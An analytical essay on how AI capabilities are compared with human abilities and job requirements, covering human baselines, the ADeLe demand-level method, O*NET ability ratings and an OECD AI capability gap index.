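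*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a competition with abstract puzzles, cites a human study showing that people with no prior training can solve every task in its puzzle set, ARC-AGI-2. This means that low scores can't be blamed on impossible puzzles, but it doesn't show how many puzzles a typical person would solve. If half of the people who tried each puzzle failed, every puzzle would still be solvable, but the average person would get only half of them right.

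Pay and effort can also change the result. Participants gain by finishing quickly if they are paid a flat fee, but a bonus for correct answers rewards care. If the people in a sample hurry, their median falls and the AI's percentile rises, even if the AI hasn't improved. Burnell and colleagues call for a "large sample" in their proposed protocol, but they don't specify its size, the participants' country or their pay. These details would be easy to add, and readers will need them to interpret the first real profiles.

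Models pose a similar problem with effort. zxsimon worries that no single prompt shows the best a model can do, and suggests reporting results over a range of prompts. If the AI gets several prompts and each person gets only one attempt, the comparison would favour the AI unless the report uses its average result across prompts instead of its best.

### Do the same abilities cluster in AI?

CHC theory describes how people differ. Testers who use it for AI usually assume that tests that measure a single ability in people also measure a single ability in a machine. If that is wrong, a machine's score on a few reasoning puzzles may be weak evidence of its ability in the rest of the reasoning domain.

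Some evidence suggests that AI abilities rise together. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, seven of the ten domain scores went up and none went down. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which compares debates about general intelligence in people and machines, recounts an early claim of this kind by Bubeck and colleagues. In "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", they showed that GPT-4 could solve novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law, and they took this breadth as a sign of general intelligence.

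Yet Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 a score of 0 for on-the-spot reasoning. The difference may come from the meaning of "novel". A model can answer a new legal question with methods it learned from thousands of old ones, but the reasoning domain is meant for problems that people can't solve through learned habits alone. People who pass exams in both medicine and law can nearly always solve a simple unfamiliar puzzle, but passing such exams didn't show that GPT-4 could.

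Long-term memory gives the clearest evidence that AI abilities don't follow the human pattern. In people, wide knowledge is a sign of a good ability to learn, because they must once have been able to store what they know. GPT-5 scored 9 out of 10 for knowledge but 0 for storing anything new. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or within a single context. An AI system can therefore have wide knowledge and no ability to store new memories, a combination that is rare in people.

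Lothian's results also fit poorly with the idea that planning is a single ability. Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model from Google, averaged 71.1 on the staff rotas, while Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models of early 2026, averaged 63.1. But on the large rotas, Opus scored 47.6 and Gemma 39.4. So even within one kind of planning task, which model does better depends on the size of the problem. Part of the gap may be due to chance, however, and one benchmark isn't enough to establish a pattern.

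With only GPT-4 and GPT-5 to compare, any two domains in which both scores changed will correlate perfectly, so two models can't show how abilities group together. A proper check would give the same tests to many models, work out which scores rise and fall together, and compare the groups with those found in people. Even then, models from different companies may share training data and methods, so a hundred models provide less independent evidence than a hundred people. If the newest models are better at everything, the analysis will also find a strong general factor that reflects little more than release dates. Comparing models of similar age and size would be more informative. Another simple check would be to see whether Turn Bench and Lothian's rotas, which are both meant to test executive functions, rank the same models in the same order.

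A more basic problem with human tests is that they may measure something different in a machine. Repeating a string of eight digits tests a person's working memory because the person has to hold the digits in mind after hearing them. A language model still has the digits in its input, so a perfect score may show only that it can copy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* calls it an open question whether adapted test items measure the same property in machines as in people, and adds that evidence from human testing can't answer it.

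On this evidence, AI systems seem to share a broad tendency to improve, but the finer divisions of human ability are a poor guide to what an individual system can do. The ten domains are useful as a checklist. They led testers to examine long-term memory storage, which knowledge exams alone would have missed. But within each domain, evaluators have to test many of the narrow abilities directly, because they can't infer them from a few as a psychologist can with a person.

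### Leaked tests

Human tests may also appear in an AI system's training data, along with answers and explanations. A high score may then reflect memory of the test instead of the ability it was designed to measure. Burnell and colleagues reject many existing benchmarks, including good ones, because their items are public.

To stop systems from memorising answers, Burnell and colleagues want private test items, and Lothian's program generates new rotas automatically. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that their definition is a list of tasks, not a dataset, so anyone can write new questions and check the answers by hand. However, two evaluators with different questions may give the same system different scores.

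New items solve the problem of memorised answers, but they don't remove the effect of practice. A model trained on thousands of number-series puzzles will do better on the next one, just as a child coached for an entrance exam does, and most adults in the comparison sample won't have had that practice. Varying the format helps, because practice on one kind of puzzle is less useful for another. Giving people some practice would also make the comparison fairer, though no human sample could work through as many examples as a model does in training.

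Whether practice matters depends on what the score is for. An employer has no reason to mind coaching if it also makes a system better at real planning. Researchers would have to compare test scores with performance at work to find out whether it does. zxsimon notes that there are decades of such research on people but very little on language models, and doesn't claim that a system with a good score on Turn Bench would also do well on real tasks.

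## Inferring a capability profile from test items graded by difficulty

ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) grades existing questions by how much of each ability they require, whereas evaluators who test AI one ability at a time have to decide in advance which questions measure which ability. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) graded 16,108 questions this way and inferred the abilities of 15 language models from the questions each model got right. *Nature* published a later version of the paper in 2026.

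### Eighteen rubrics

A demand level is how much of one capability a question requires, here on a scale from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high). Zhou and colleagues wrote a rubric for each of 18 scales. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. Each rubric describes six levels, with three sample questions per level. For example, in a well-known test of false beliefs, Sally looks for her marble in the basket where she left it because she doesn't know that Anne has moved it. This test may be at level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

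The other two scales, volume and atypicality, measure features that affect a question's difficulty but not the ability it requires. Volume reflects how long a competent person would take to read and complete a question. Ten easy additions need no more skill than one, but a system that gets 98% of such sums right will get all ten right only about 82% of the time. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared online, in textbooks or in tests, where a model could have memorised the answer. A separate figure, unguessability, is the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

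People needed 30 to 60 minutes to grade 50 questions on a single rubric. At that rate, all 289,944 grades would have taken at least 2,900 hours, so OpenAI's GPT-4o did the grading instead. For each grade, it received one rubric and one question, reasoned step by step, and then gave a whole number from 0 to 5.

The questions came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, including law school admission tests, chemistry problems, medical calculations and mathematics olympiads. All have answers that a grader can check objectively. The project website, Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, lists how many questions came from each task. These counts add up to 16,108, but the table's printed total is 16,308. Of the 15 models, six were from OpenAI, from the old Babbage-002 to o1, and five were Llama models from Meta. The other four were small models that DeepSeek trained on the output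 of its much larger R1, a process called distillation.

### From answers to an ability level

To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, one could sort all the questions by their level on that scale and see where the model starts to fail. But a question that needs only a little science may need a lot of law. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep a question at level l of scale i only if

x_i = l, and x_j ≤ l for every other scale j,

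where x_i is its demand on scale i. For natural science, this leaves 3,785 of the 16,108 questions.

They next plot the model's success rate at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve to the points. If m is the demand level at which the curve crosses 50% and s is its steepness, the predicted success rate at demand level d is

P(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(s·(d − m))).

The paper's formal definition of ability is the area under this curve from level 0 upwards. For a curve of this form, the area is

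ln(1 + e^(s·m)) / s.

With m = 4.3 and s = 1, the area is 4.31, so in most cases ability is about the level at which the model succeeds half the time. The two can differ for weak models with flat curves. With m = 0.5 and s = 0.5, for example, the area is 1.65. The area can't be negative, which is one reason they chose it.

Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it should correctly answer about half the questions at that level, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5. Its overall score on the selected questions was 62%. Adding 500 copies of each of the 699 questions at level 5 would lower that score to below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3 because the success rate at each level would be the same. The estimate uses no results from other models, so it doesn't change when a new model appears, whereas the factors from a factor analysis can.

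### One question and two systems

GPT-4o graded one question, about a 58-year-old man, at level 5 for knowledge of applied sciences (which include medicine), level 3 for logical reasoning and level 2 for quantitative reasoning. The table compares these demands with the profiles of two invented systems.

| Scale | Question requires | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of applied sciences | 5 | 3 | 7 |
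| Logical reasoning | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 7 | 5 |

The two systems have the same average ability, but System A should fail this question because it lacks the medical knowledge, even though it reasons well enough for a much harder one. System B exceeds all three demands and should succeed.

The supplement to the *Nature* paper gives a simple way to turn such gaps into probabilities. For an ability a and a demand d, the chance of success on that scale alone is

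1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d))).

System A gets 12% for applied sciences and over 98% for each kind of reasoning. System B gets 88%, 88% and 95% for the same three abilities. If the question requires all three and failures are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the product of the three figures, about 12% for System A and 74% for System B.

Multiplying 18 such figures would put the predicted success rate near zero for almost every question, so Zhou and colleagues instead test several kinds of average, including the geometric mean, and add a term for guessing. As with the AGI score, averaging can let strengths hide a fatal weakness. For example, if System A had ample ability on the other 17 scales, the geometric mean of the 18 figures, without the guessing term, would be about 89%. The best version of the formula ranks questions fairly well, but its predicted success rates are off by about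 11 percentage points on average. The gaps between abilities and demands are therefore more useful for explaining a failure than for calculating its probability.

### What the benchmarks measured

The demand levels show which of the 20 benchmarks mix several abilities or cover only a narrow band of difficulty. A set of Chinese civil service questions is meant to measure logical reasoning, but Zhou and colleagues found that the questions also require considerable competence on almost every other scale. Several benchmarks of reasoning about time cover such a narrow range of difficulty that they can hardly distinguish a good system from an excellent one.

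Most benchmarks also did not measure some abilities. Most questions were at level 0 for understanding other minds and for spatial reasoning, so a model could do very well overall with little of either ability. MMLU-Pro, the broad academic test, covered a wide range of demands, so it is a useful source of questions, but its single percentage score is hard to interpret.

### How training changed the profiles

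Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, with small and distilled models reaching lower levels on the knowledge scales than large ones. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, were stronger in logic and quantitative reasoning and better at picking out relevant information and understanding other minds. These gains appeared even in a distilled model with only 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). That model answered 55.5% of all questions correctly, compared with 46.3% for a Llama model with 11 billion. Distillation worked less well for spatial reasoning, which may need both a large model and a long chain of thought.

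The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training because the reasoning models could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer and the others only 2,000. Some of the models also came from different families, with different training data. The gain in understanding other minds is especially uncertain because only about 300 questions tested it, and Zhou and colleagues advise caution.

They also found diminishing returns to model size. The largest Llama model has 405 billion parameters and the next largest has 90 billion, but their abilities were close on nearly every scale. Ability estimates are less prone to saturation than overall scores, so they are better evidence that adding parameters alone was yielding smaller gains.

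### Predicting single answers

If the demand levels capture what makes a question hard, they should predict which questions a model will get wrong. To test this, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model. Each predictor estimated the probability of a correct answer using only the question's 18 demand levels and its unguessability. They compared these predictors with one that used a numerical summary of the question's words, and with a small Llama model trained on the full text.

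The table shows how well each method ranked questions, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the stronger ones. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a question the model got right received a higher predicted probability than one it got wrong, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Word summary | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
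| Tasks left out of training | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

The demand levels ranked questions no better than the trained Llama on familiar tasks, but they did better on unfamiliar ones. They needed about 4 seconds of training, compared with 300 hours for the Llama. Their probabilities were also more accurate. On benchmarks left out of training, their predicted success rates were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the trained Llama.

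The 88% accuracy that Microsoft reports seems to be the paper's AUROC of 0.882 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which is not the share of correct predictions. GPT-4o's AUROC fell to 0.826 on benchmarks left out of training. For o1, the strongest model in the study, it fell from 0.853 to 0.710, barely above the trained Llama's 0.704. Since o1 is the closest of the 15 models to today's leading systems, the average in the table may overstate how well the method would work on them.

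A much simpler predictor came close to matching the full set of demand levels. In a test reported in the supplement, GPT-4o just rated the difficulty of each question from 1 to 5. On benchmarks left out of training, this single rating had an average AUROC of 0.699, compared with 0.747 for the demand levels. Chance is 0.5, so the rating achieved about four fifths of the demand levels' improvement over chance. The separate scales do improve prediction, but they are mainly useful because they offer a reason for a failure. A hospital can't tell from a difficulty rating of 4 whether a system lacks medical knowledge or can't follow a long argument.

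### How levels relate to people

An ability of 4.3 would be easier to interpret if it corresponded to some proportion of people. Zhou and colleagues intended the levels to have such a meaning. They define level l by a group of 10^l people that has at least a 95% chance of including someone who can answer the question. If a share p of the population can answer it, the chance that at least one of n people can is

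1 − (1 − p)^n.

The paper specifies the highest level that meets the condition, but presumably the lowest is intended, because a larger group is always more likely to include someone who knows the answer. The table gives the smallest share of people that meets the condition at each level and the paper's rougher rule of one person in 10^(l−1).

| Level | Group size | Smallest share who can answer | Rough rule |
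|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 26% | Everyone |
| 2 | 100 | 3% | 1 in 10 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 1 in 100 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.003% | 1 in 10,000 |

The evidence for these proportions is thin. For the knowledge scales, Zhou and colleagues matched levels 1 to 5 roughly to elementary, middle, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. They estimated the proportions from statistics on how many people reach each stage, taking account of specialisation, and then applied them to the other scales as a rule of thumb. But school attendance is weak evidence of how many people can solve a level 4 problem in logic or attention, and the preprint doesn't report testing the questions on a human sample. It also doesn't specify the population, and one adult in 1,000 could mean something quite different in Norway than in Niger.

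Under the rough rule, Llama's 4.3 in natural science would mean that it can answer half of the questions that only about one person in 2,000 could answer, but the study doesn't test whether that is true. The profiles compare machines with one another and with the demands of questions, and they don't yet show what share of people a machine can match. Giving a sample of the questions to a few thousand adults would be enough to check the lower levels. Checking the top levels would require far more people, or specialists, because almost nobody in an ordinary sample would answer correctly.

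The scales are also meant to support ratios, so that a level 6 question would be twice as demanding as a level 3 question. But even if each level were ten times rarer than the last, that wouldn't show that demand doubles between levels 3 and 6. It seems safer to treat the levels as an ordering with roughly even steps.

### A language model as examiner

GPT-4o was one of the 15 models in the study, but it also graded the questions by difficulty and, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, marked the answers. This looks circular, because if GPT-4o misunderstands a question, it may grade the question as easy and then get it wrong, or mark another model's mistake as correct.

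Several checks make this less worrying. Five of the paper's authors graded 900 questions by hand, three to each question, and discussed their larger disagreements until they reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 means identical grades and 0 means agreement no better than random grading. Before their discussion, the human graders' agreement with one another averaged 0.83. For two graders on a six-level scale, 0.86 corresponds to a typical difference of about one level. That is good enough for averages over thousands of questions, but a single grade of 3 could easily be a 2 or a 4. A hand check of 100 marked answers found 98 marked correctly.

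In the supplement, two other language models repeated the grading. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the human consensus almost as well as GPT-4o did, and its grades predicted success about equally well. A much smaller Llama model did somewhat worse on both counts. GPT-4o was the easiest model to predict no matter which of the three did the grading. This is probably the best evidence against the charge of circularity, that GPT-4o had really graded its own weaknesses.

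These checks are weakest for the hardest questions. The five human graders admitted to gaps in their knowledge on some of them, and a language model that can't solve a problem may not recognise what it requires. GPT-4o also helped to choose the questions by flagging those that seemed to have a wrong answer, depend on opinion or be ambiguous. Zhou and colleagues removed 16% of the original set on this basis. A person who checked 50 of the questions flagged for wrong answers agreed with GPT-4o on 32%, disagreed on 6% and couldn't tell for the rest. The filter surely removed many faulty questions, but it may also have removed some that were too hard for GPT-4o.

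If, in a few years, a newer model grades the difficulty of new questions half a level higher than today's grader would, AI systems will seem to have improved even if they haven't. To keep the scale fixed, researchers will need to have each new grader regrade a common set of old questions.

### Demands that rise together

Hard questions tend to be hard in several ways at once, so a wrong answer often doesn't show which ability was missing. In ADeLe, the scale for forming concepts and abstractions overlaps most with the others. Only two pairs of scales have correlations above 0.8, and both include it.

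Zhou and colleagues reply that two abilities can be distinct even if existing tests rarely separate them. The question about Sally's marble requires a strong understanding of other minds but no arithmetic, which shows that the two concepts differ. But measuring a model's abilities separately requires enough questions of this kind.

The rule for selecting questions removes a question from the logic curve if another demand is higher, but keeps it if another demand is equally high. Suppose many questions are at level 4 for both logic and abstraction, and a model is excellent at logic but poor at abstraction. It will fail those questions, which will lower its ability estimates for both. A reader of the profile might wrongly conclude that the model needs better logical reasoning.

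Good predictions don't prove that the 18 abilities are separate. In the supplement, a predictor using only five of the demand scales plus unguessability had an average AUROC of 0.742 on benchmarks left out of training, almost the same as the 0.747 for the full set. The other scales may still be worth keeping, since a scale that hardly matters for school-like questions may matter a great deal for a care worker. But on this evidence, a small difference between one model's results on two scales is not informative, although a large gap between two models on the same scale is. Questions that require a lot of one ability and little of any other would help most to separate the abilities, and test designers can use ADeLe to see which combinations are missing.

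### The top of the scale

ADeLe has few good questions at level 5 or above. The strongest models still answered many of these correctly, which puts some of their estimated abilities above 5, where there is almost no data. If a system answers 70% of level 5 questions correctly, its success rate would fall to 50% at level 6.1 on a curve with a steepness of 0.8, but at level 7.1 with a steepness of 0.4. The fitting method also adds an artificial data point for every model, a score of zero at level 20, which carries half the total weight.

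This is a serious limitation by the standards of 2026. The o1 model answered 84% of the questions, and systems that can solve nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier would probably do better, at least in mathematics. A profile of such a system based on the current questions would be largely guesswork at the highest levels. Zhou and colleagues propose adding harder questions and a second rubric that divides the current top level into levels 5 to 10+. The old grades would not change, so results for older models would remain comparable.

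Microsoft says that GPT-5 also shows gains in logic, mathematics and interpreting what users want, and that the method could extend to systems that work with images or control robots. Agents would be harder to assess because their early decisions affect what they have to do later, whereas ADeLe's questions have a fixed text and a checkable answer. For example, an assistant that books the wrong flight also has to notice the mistake and negotiate a refund, which a rubric applied to the original request would not cover. The Cambridge study of which AI systems suit which work activities builds on ADeLe, but it also has to describe a job's demands before any system starts work.

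Some researchers are extending the approach from what a system can do to what it tends to do (its propensities). *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) studies propensities and also uses ADeLe's demand levels to estimate the risk of failure before a model answers. A post by one of ADeLe's secondary authors, *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, suggests that measures of propensities could help with safety testing. These measures would need a different kind of scale, because more ability is rarely a disadvantage in answering a question, but an agent with access to a company's bank account can be too cautious as well as too bold.

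## How job requirements are described

ADeLe's rubrics can only grade questions, and most jobs aren't described as a set of questions. Researchers who compare AI with jobs usually start from a written description of the work, most often O*NET's.

O*NET's predecessor, the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, covered more than 12,000 job titles in 1991. According to the National Academies, trained analysts gathered its information by visiting work sites and by interviewing and observing workers. The US Department of Labor then funded O*NET as a replacement, and data collection in its present form began in 2000. O*NET describes far fewer occupations but uses the same scales for all of them, so a researcher can compare a billing clerk with a surgeon.

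### The entry for billing clerks

The United States had 429,800 billing and posting clerks in 2024. Their entry on O*NET OnLine, the O*NET database's public website, describes the job in several layers.

| Layer | Entries shown | Example | Who rates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 28 | Resolve discrepancies in accounting records | Workers |
| Detailed work activities | 26 | Reconcile records of sales or other financial transactions | – |
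| Broad work activities | 12 | Processing information | Workers |
| Work context | 20 | E-mail (89% use it every day) | Workers |
| Knowledge | 7 | Economics and accounting | Workers |
| Skills | 8 | Active listening | Analysts |
| Abilities | 13 | Written comprehension | Analysts |

Each task statement belongs to a single occupation. O*NET divides them into core tasks, which are central to the job, and supplemental tasks, which matter less or apply to fewer of its workers. Virginia Career VIEW, a careers site that carries O*NET's statements, lists preparing invoices and operating adding machines as core tasks on its *Billing and Posting Clerks* page.

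Detailed work activities restate the tasks in more general terms. For example, weighing envelopes to find the right postage corresponds to the activity "Weigh parcels to determine shipping costs", which a warehouse worker might also do. A researcher who has decided whether AI can do this activity can reuse the decision for every occupation that includes it.

Abilities are the most general layer. O*NET has 52 of them: 21 cognitive, 12 sensory, 10 psychomotor (controlling movements and objects) and 9 physical. The clerk's page lists 13, starting with near vision and written comprehension. It also includes problem sensitivity, the ability to notice that something is wrong without necessarily solving it. A clerk uses it to notice when an order and a delivery note don't match.

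### Who supplies the ratings

O*NET asks workers to fill in questionnaires about their tasks, activities, knowledge and working conditions. For small or new occupations, where a sample of workers is hard to find, it can ask experts instead. O*NET's *Supporting Statement Part B* (2018) requires an expert to have worked in the occupation for at least a year, to have five years' experience of it as a worker, trainer or supervisor, and to have had some contact with it in the last six months.

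Trained analysts rate the skills and abilities, using information from workers. *O\*NET Analyst Ratings of Occupational Abilities* (Burgoyne and Reeder, 2025) gives two reasons for having analysts rather than workers do the rating: analysts probably understand terms such as "category flexibility" better, and some workers may inflate their ratings in the hope of influencing pay or training.

Eight analysts rate each occupation on all 52 abilities. The latest round covered 78 occupations, including secondary-school teachers and file clerks but not billing clerks. Over ten yearly rounds, the analysts produced 965 sets of ratings for the roughly 900 occupations in the database, which averages about one new set per occupation each decade.

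The ability ratings build on the work of the psychologist Edwin Fleishman, who described tasks by the human abilities they require and asked people familiar with the work to rate each ability. He co-wrote the *O\*NET Final Technical Report* (1997), which presented the O\*NET prototype. The report defines abilities as fairly lasting attributes of a person that affect performance on a range of tasks. This is close to what AI researchers mean by a capability, except that a person's deductive reasoning changes little from year to year, while an AI product's may change with the next release.

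### Importance and level

Analysts give each ability two ratings. Importance, from 1 to 5, is how much the ability matters to doing the job. Level, from 0 to 7, is how much of the ability the job requires. The public website converts both to a scale of 0 to 100. If I is the importance and L the level, the converted scores are

100 × (I − 1) / 4 for importance, and 100 × L / 7 for level.

Examples of work at different levels show what the numbers mean. In O*NET OnLine's *Browse by O*NET Data*, feeding domestic animals is at level 14 for knowledge of biology, studying the effects of pollution on marine life is at 71, and isolating a new virus is at 100. Knowledge of biology can be very important to a job even if the level required is low. For example, a farmhand may need to know how to feed animals throughout the day.

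The analysts' average ratings for three kinds of manager, published by O*NET, show the same difference on a smaller scale.

| Occupation | Ability | Importance | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources managers | Selective attention | 3.50 | 2.88 |
| Human resources managers | Mathematical reasoning | 3.00 | 3.25 |
| Sales managers | Information ordering | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Sales managers | Mathematical reasoning | 2.88 | 3.75 |
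| Construction managers | Mathematical reasoning | 3.50 | 3.75 |

For human resources managers, selective attention (concentrating without being distracted) is more important than mathematical reasoning, but the job requires it at a lower level. Sales and construction managers need the same level of mathematical reasoning, though it is much more important in construction. The second comparison is more reliable because it involves only one ability, whereas a level of 3 in attention isn't necessarily as demanding as a level of 3 in mathematics.

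Suppose an AI system could be placed on these scales and reached level 3.25 on every ability. It would meet a sales manager's requirement for information ordering but fall half a level short in mathematical reasoning. Importance alone would not reveal this shortfall, but it helps show how much the shortfall matters.

Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025), in *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, combine the two ratings into one number by multiplying an ability's importance by its "prevalence", which appears to be the level rating. An ability with importance 4 and level 2 therefore scores 8, as does one with importance 2 and level 4. The product may be good enough for ranking occupations, but it can't show whether a system meets a requirement.

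Europe's classification, ESCO (European Skills, Competences, Qualifications and Occupations), marks skills as essential or optional for an occupation but gives neither rating. Open Risk Manual's *ISCO Occupation Group 2330.1 Secondary School Teacher*, which seems to follow ESCO, includes "Perform Classroom Management" and "Give Constructive Feedback" among a teacher's essential skills. Such a list is useful for writing a job advertisement, but it can't be used to judge whether a teacher who can manage ten quiet pupils is good enough. A researcher who needs levels for European jobs could take them from O*NET through the crosswalk in O*NET OnLine's *Occupation keyword search*, if the matched jobs are alike.

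### How far the analysts agree

The eight analysts rarely differ by much. In the latest round, the standard deviation of their ratings was typically 0.35, the same as if seven analysts chose one number and the eighth was a point away. The standard error of their average is therefore about 0.13 (0.35/√8). O*NET flags a rating as too uncertain if its standard error exceeds 0.51, because the 95% margin of error is then more than one point in each direction. Only 11 of 4,056 level ratings exceeded that limit.

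Burgoyne and Reeder also measured how consistently the analysts rank occupations on a given ability. If one analyst's ratings have a reliability of r, the average of k analysts has a reliability of

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

For the required level of oral comprehension, the reliability of one analyst's rating (r) is 0.72, which gives 0.95 for eight analysts together. The median for the level ratings of all 52 abilities is also 0.95. Ratings of the importance of selective attention are the least reliable, at 0.17 for one analyst and 0.62 for eight.

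The low figure arises because selective attention varies little in importance between occupations, not because analysts find it especially hard to rate. The typical error in their average rating is 0.13 points for selective attention and 0.14 for mathematical reasoning, which has a reliability of 0.95. The reported figures imply that mathematical reasoning varies about three times as much in importance between occupations. Nearly every job needs someone who can concentrate, so the selective attention rating is a poor way to tell jobs apart, even though it may be accurate.

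The agreement is also partly a result of the procedure. *O*NET Analyst Occupational Abilities Ratings* (Fleisher and Tsacoumis, 2012) describes a change that lets analysts see an occupation's earlier ratings when they rate it again. Burgoyne and Reeder suggest that agreement drops slightly in rounds with many new occupations because the analysts have no earlier ratings to consult. All eight analysts also read the same descriptions, so they can agree closely on a wrong rating if a description leaves something out.

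### Problems with using job databases to measure AI

O*NET was designed to describe work done by people. Its skills emphasise what distinguishes one adult from another, as Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, the Cambridge study that builds on ADeLe. O*NET may therefore leave out abilities that all adults share, even though an AI system may lack them.

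This criticism applies less to the 52 abilities, which include memorization and selective attention. In the latest round, the analysts found every cognitive ability except spatial orientation relevant to all 78 occupations. But memorization isn't among the 13 abilities shown on the clerk's page, so researchers who checked GPT-5 against that page instead of the full ratings could miss its score of zero for storing new memories.

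Even the full list fits AI badly. Of the 52 abilities, 31 are physical, psychomotor or sensory, which is why Prunty and colleagues consider Fleishman's approach too centred on humans. Near vision comes first on the clerk's page because people read invoices with their eyes, but a program that receives invoices as data doesn't need it. None of the four groups of abilities is social, so a researcher who wants to know how well a clerk must understand customers has to look at the skills instead, where the closest entries are active listening and speaking.

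Task statements leave out much of what makes work difficult. "Resolve discrepancies in accounting records" doesn't mention which records a clerk has learned to distrust, which customers always pay late, who must approve a correction, or who is responsible if it is wrong. The section on work context helps a little. In it, 53% of clerks said being exact is extremely important, and 37% said their decisions have important results. But these answers describe the whole job, so they don't show which tasks an employer should be most cautious about giving to AI.

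*The O*NET content model*, a review of the database, praises its scope and sampling but finds gaps, duplication and vague or overly complex wording. The clerk's detailed activities include both "Prepare financial documents" and "Prepare financial documents, reports, or budgets", so a measure that counts activities may count some work twice.

A single entry also covers people who do quite different work. Medical billers and bank statement clerks share this one, though a medical biller may never cancel a check. The Bureau of Labor Statistics records some of this variation in its survey of job requirements. In 2024, 64.6% of secondary-school teachers had to reach at or below shoulder height and 35.4% did not, so an average rating for teachers would describe neither group.

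Old entries can distort results too. Seven of the clerk's 28 tasks concern paper checks, so a measure that gave every task equal weight would treat checks as a quarter of the job. O*NET publishes the date of each ability rating, so researchers can identify old ones. Its staff have also had to update some examples on the level scales, which could change a rating even if the job stayed the same.

Prunty and colleagues argue that the demands of work change far more slowly than AI does, which makes them a steadier basis for comparison. This seems right for a year or two, but not for a decade. Lewandowski and colleagues used an index of exposure to AI, which measures how far the abilities a job uses overlap with what AI can do. They found that exposure rose in high-income countries between the early 2010s and the early 2020s, mainly because people in the same occupations were doing different tasks.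 AI may speed up this change in tasks. If software prepares the routine invoices, clerks will spend more time on disputes, and the job may require a higher level of reasoning than its old entry shows.

The occupations described are also American. Lewandowski and colleagues found that differences in tasks explain about 78% of the variation in exposure between countries, while differences in the mix of occupations explain 22%. A clerk in a country where offices have few computers may do much less work that AI can help with than an American clerk does.

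### Surveys and language models as remedies

Lewandowski and colleagues tried to correct for national differences by using surveys in which workers describe what they do. They chose 18 questions from an OECD survey of adults, such as how often people calculate prices or use spreadsheets. With American data, they estimated how the answers relate to O*NET's ability ratings, and then applied those relationships to workers in other countries. In simplified form, the predicted rating of ability j for a worker is

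β_j1·Q_1 + β_j2·Q_2 + … + β_jN·Q_N,

where Q_n is the answer to question n and β_jn is how strongly that answer is associated with the ability in the United States. Across broad groups of American occupations, the resulting exposure index had a correlation of 0.91 with the original based on O*NET.

That is a good match, but the researchers had fitted the β values to American ratings, so it doesn't show that the method works elsewhere. The survey also can't separate some abilities, because the estimates for memorization, originality and written comprehension all depend on the same three questions, about giving presentations, planning one's own activities and using e-mail. The method is more convincing for correcting estimates of the overall exposure of a country's workers than for describing what any one job requires.

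Researchers can also ask workers about capabilities chosen with AI in mind, as Prunty and colleagues did with 410 employees. That survey measured how important each capability was, but not the level required. The OECD plans to ask job experts what level each task requires on its nine scales, and then use AI to extend their judgements to the tens of thousands of tasks in O*NET and ESCO. Another method is to have people or language models judge whether AI can do a task, but those answers go out of date when AI improves.

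In an early example, the OECD rates a teacher's task, "Adapting teaching methods and instructional materials to meet students' varying needs and interests", at level 5 in language and social interaction and level 4 in problem solving, but calls the ratings tentative.

GPT-4o's close agreement with people on ADeLe's questions is encouraging, but a task statement contains far less detail than a test question. One teacher may adapt a worksheet for two pupils who read slowly, while another rebuilds a whole course for children who have just arrived in the country. Both are doing the OECD's example task, but probably at different levels. A language model's single rating for the task has to be based on a typical teacher, and several models may agree only because their ratings are based on the same one. It would be better to grade examples of the actual work, such as worksheets before and after a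 teacher changed them. Prunty and colleagues considered this, but found that suitable collections of real tasks don't exist for most jobs.

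## Scoring occupations by the gap between requirements and AI capabilities

*The OECD AI exposure measure*, published in May 2026, compares the levels that roughly 900 occupations require on the nine scales of the AI Capability Indicators with the levels AI has reached. It combines the differences for each occupation into a single number, the AI Capability Gap index. A low number means that AI is close to meeting the job's requirements, which the OECD treats as high exposure. An OECD technical report also contains an "AI Catch-Up Index", apparently a forerunner, that links the scales to occupational data.

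The gap depends as much on the required levels as on the AI ratings. If the OECD followed its plan to use AI to extend job experts' judgements, most of the 900 profiles are estimates, and an error in how the method processes job descriptions could affect hundreds of occupations at once.

### From nine gaps to one number

The OECD's abstract describes the index in words, but the reported scores limit what the formula can be. If R_k is the level an occupation requires on scale k and A_k is the level AI has reached, the simplest formula that fits is

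G = max(0, R_1 − A_1) + max(0, R_2 − A_2) + … + max(0, R_9 − A_9).

Here max(0, R_k − A_k) is the shortfall on one scale, or zero if AI already meets the requirement. AI is rated 2 or 3 on each five-level scale, so no single shortfall can exceed 3, but some groups of occupations score above 5. Unless the OECD rescaled its results, it must have added the shortfalls instead of averaging them. An occupation that needed level 5 on all nine scales would then score 23.

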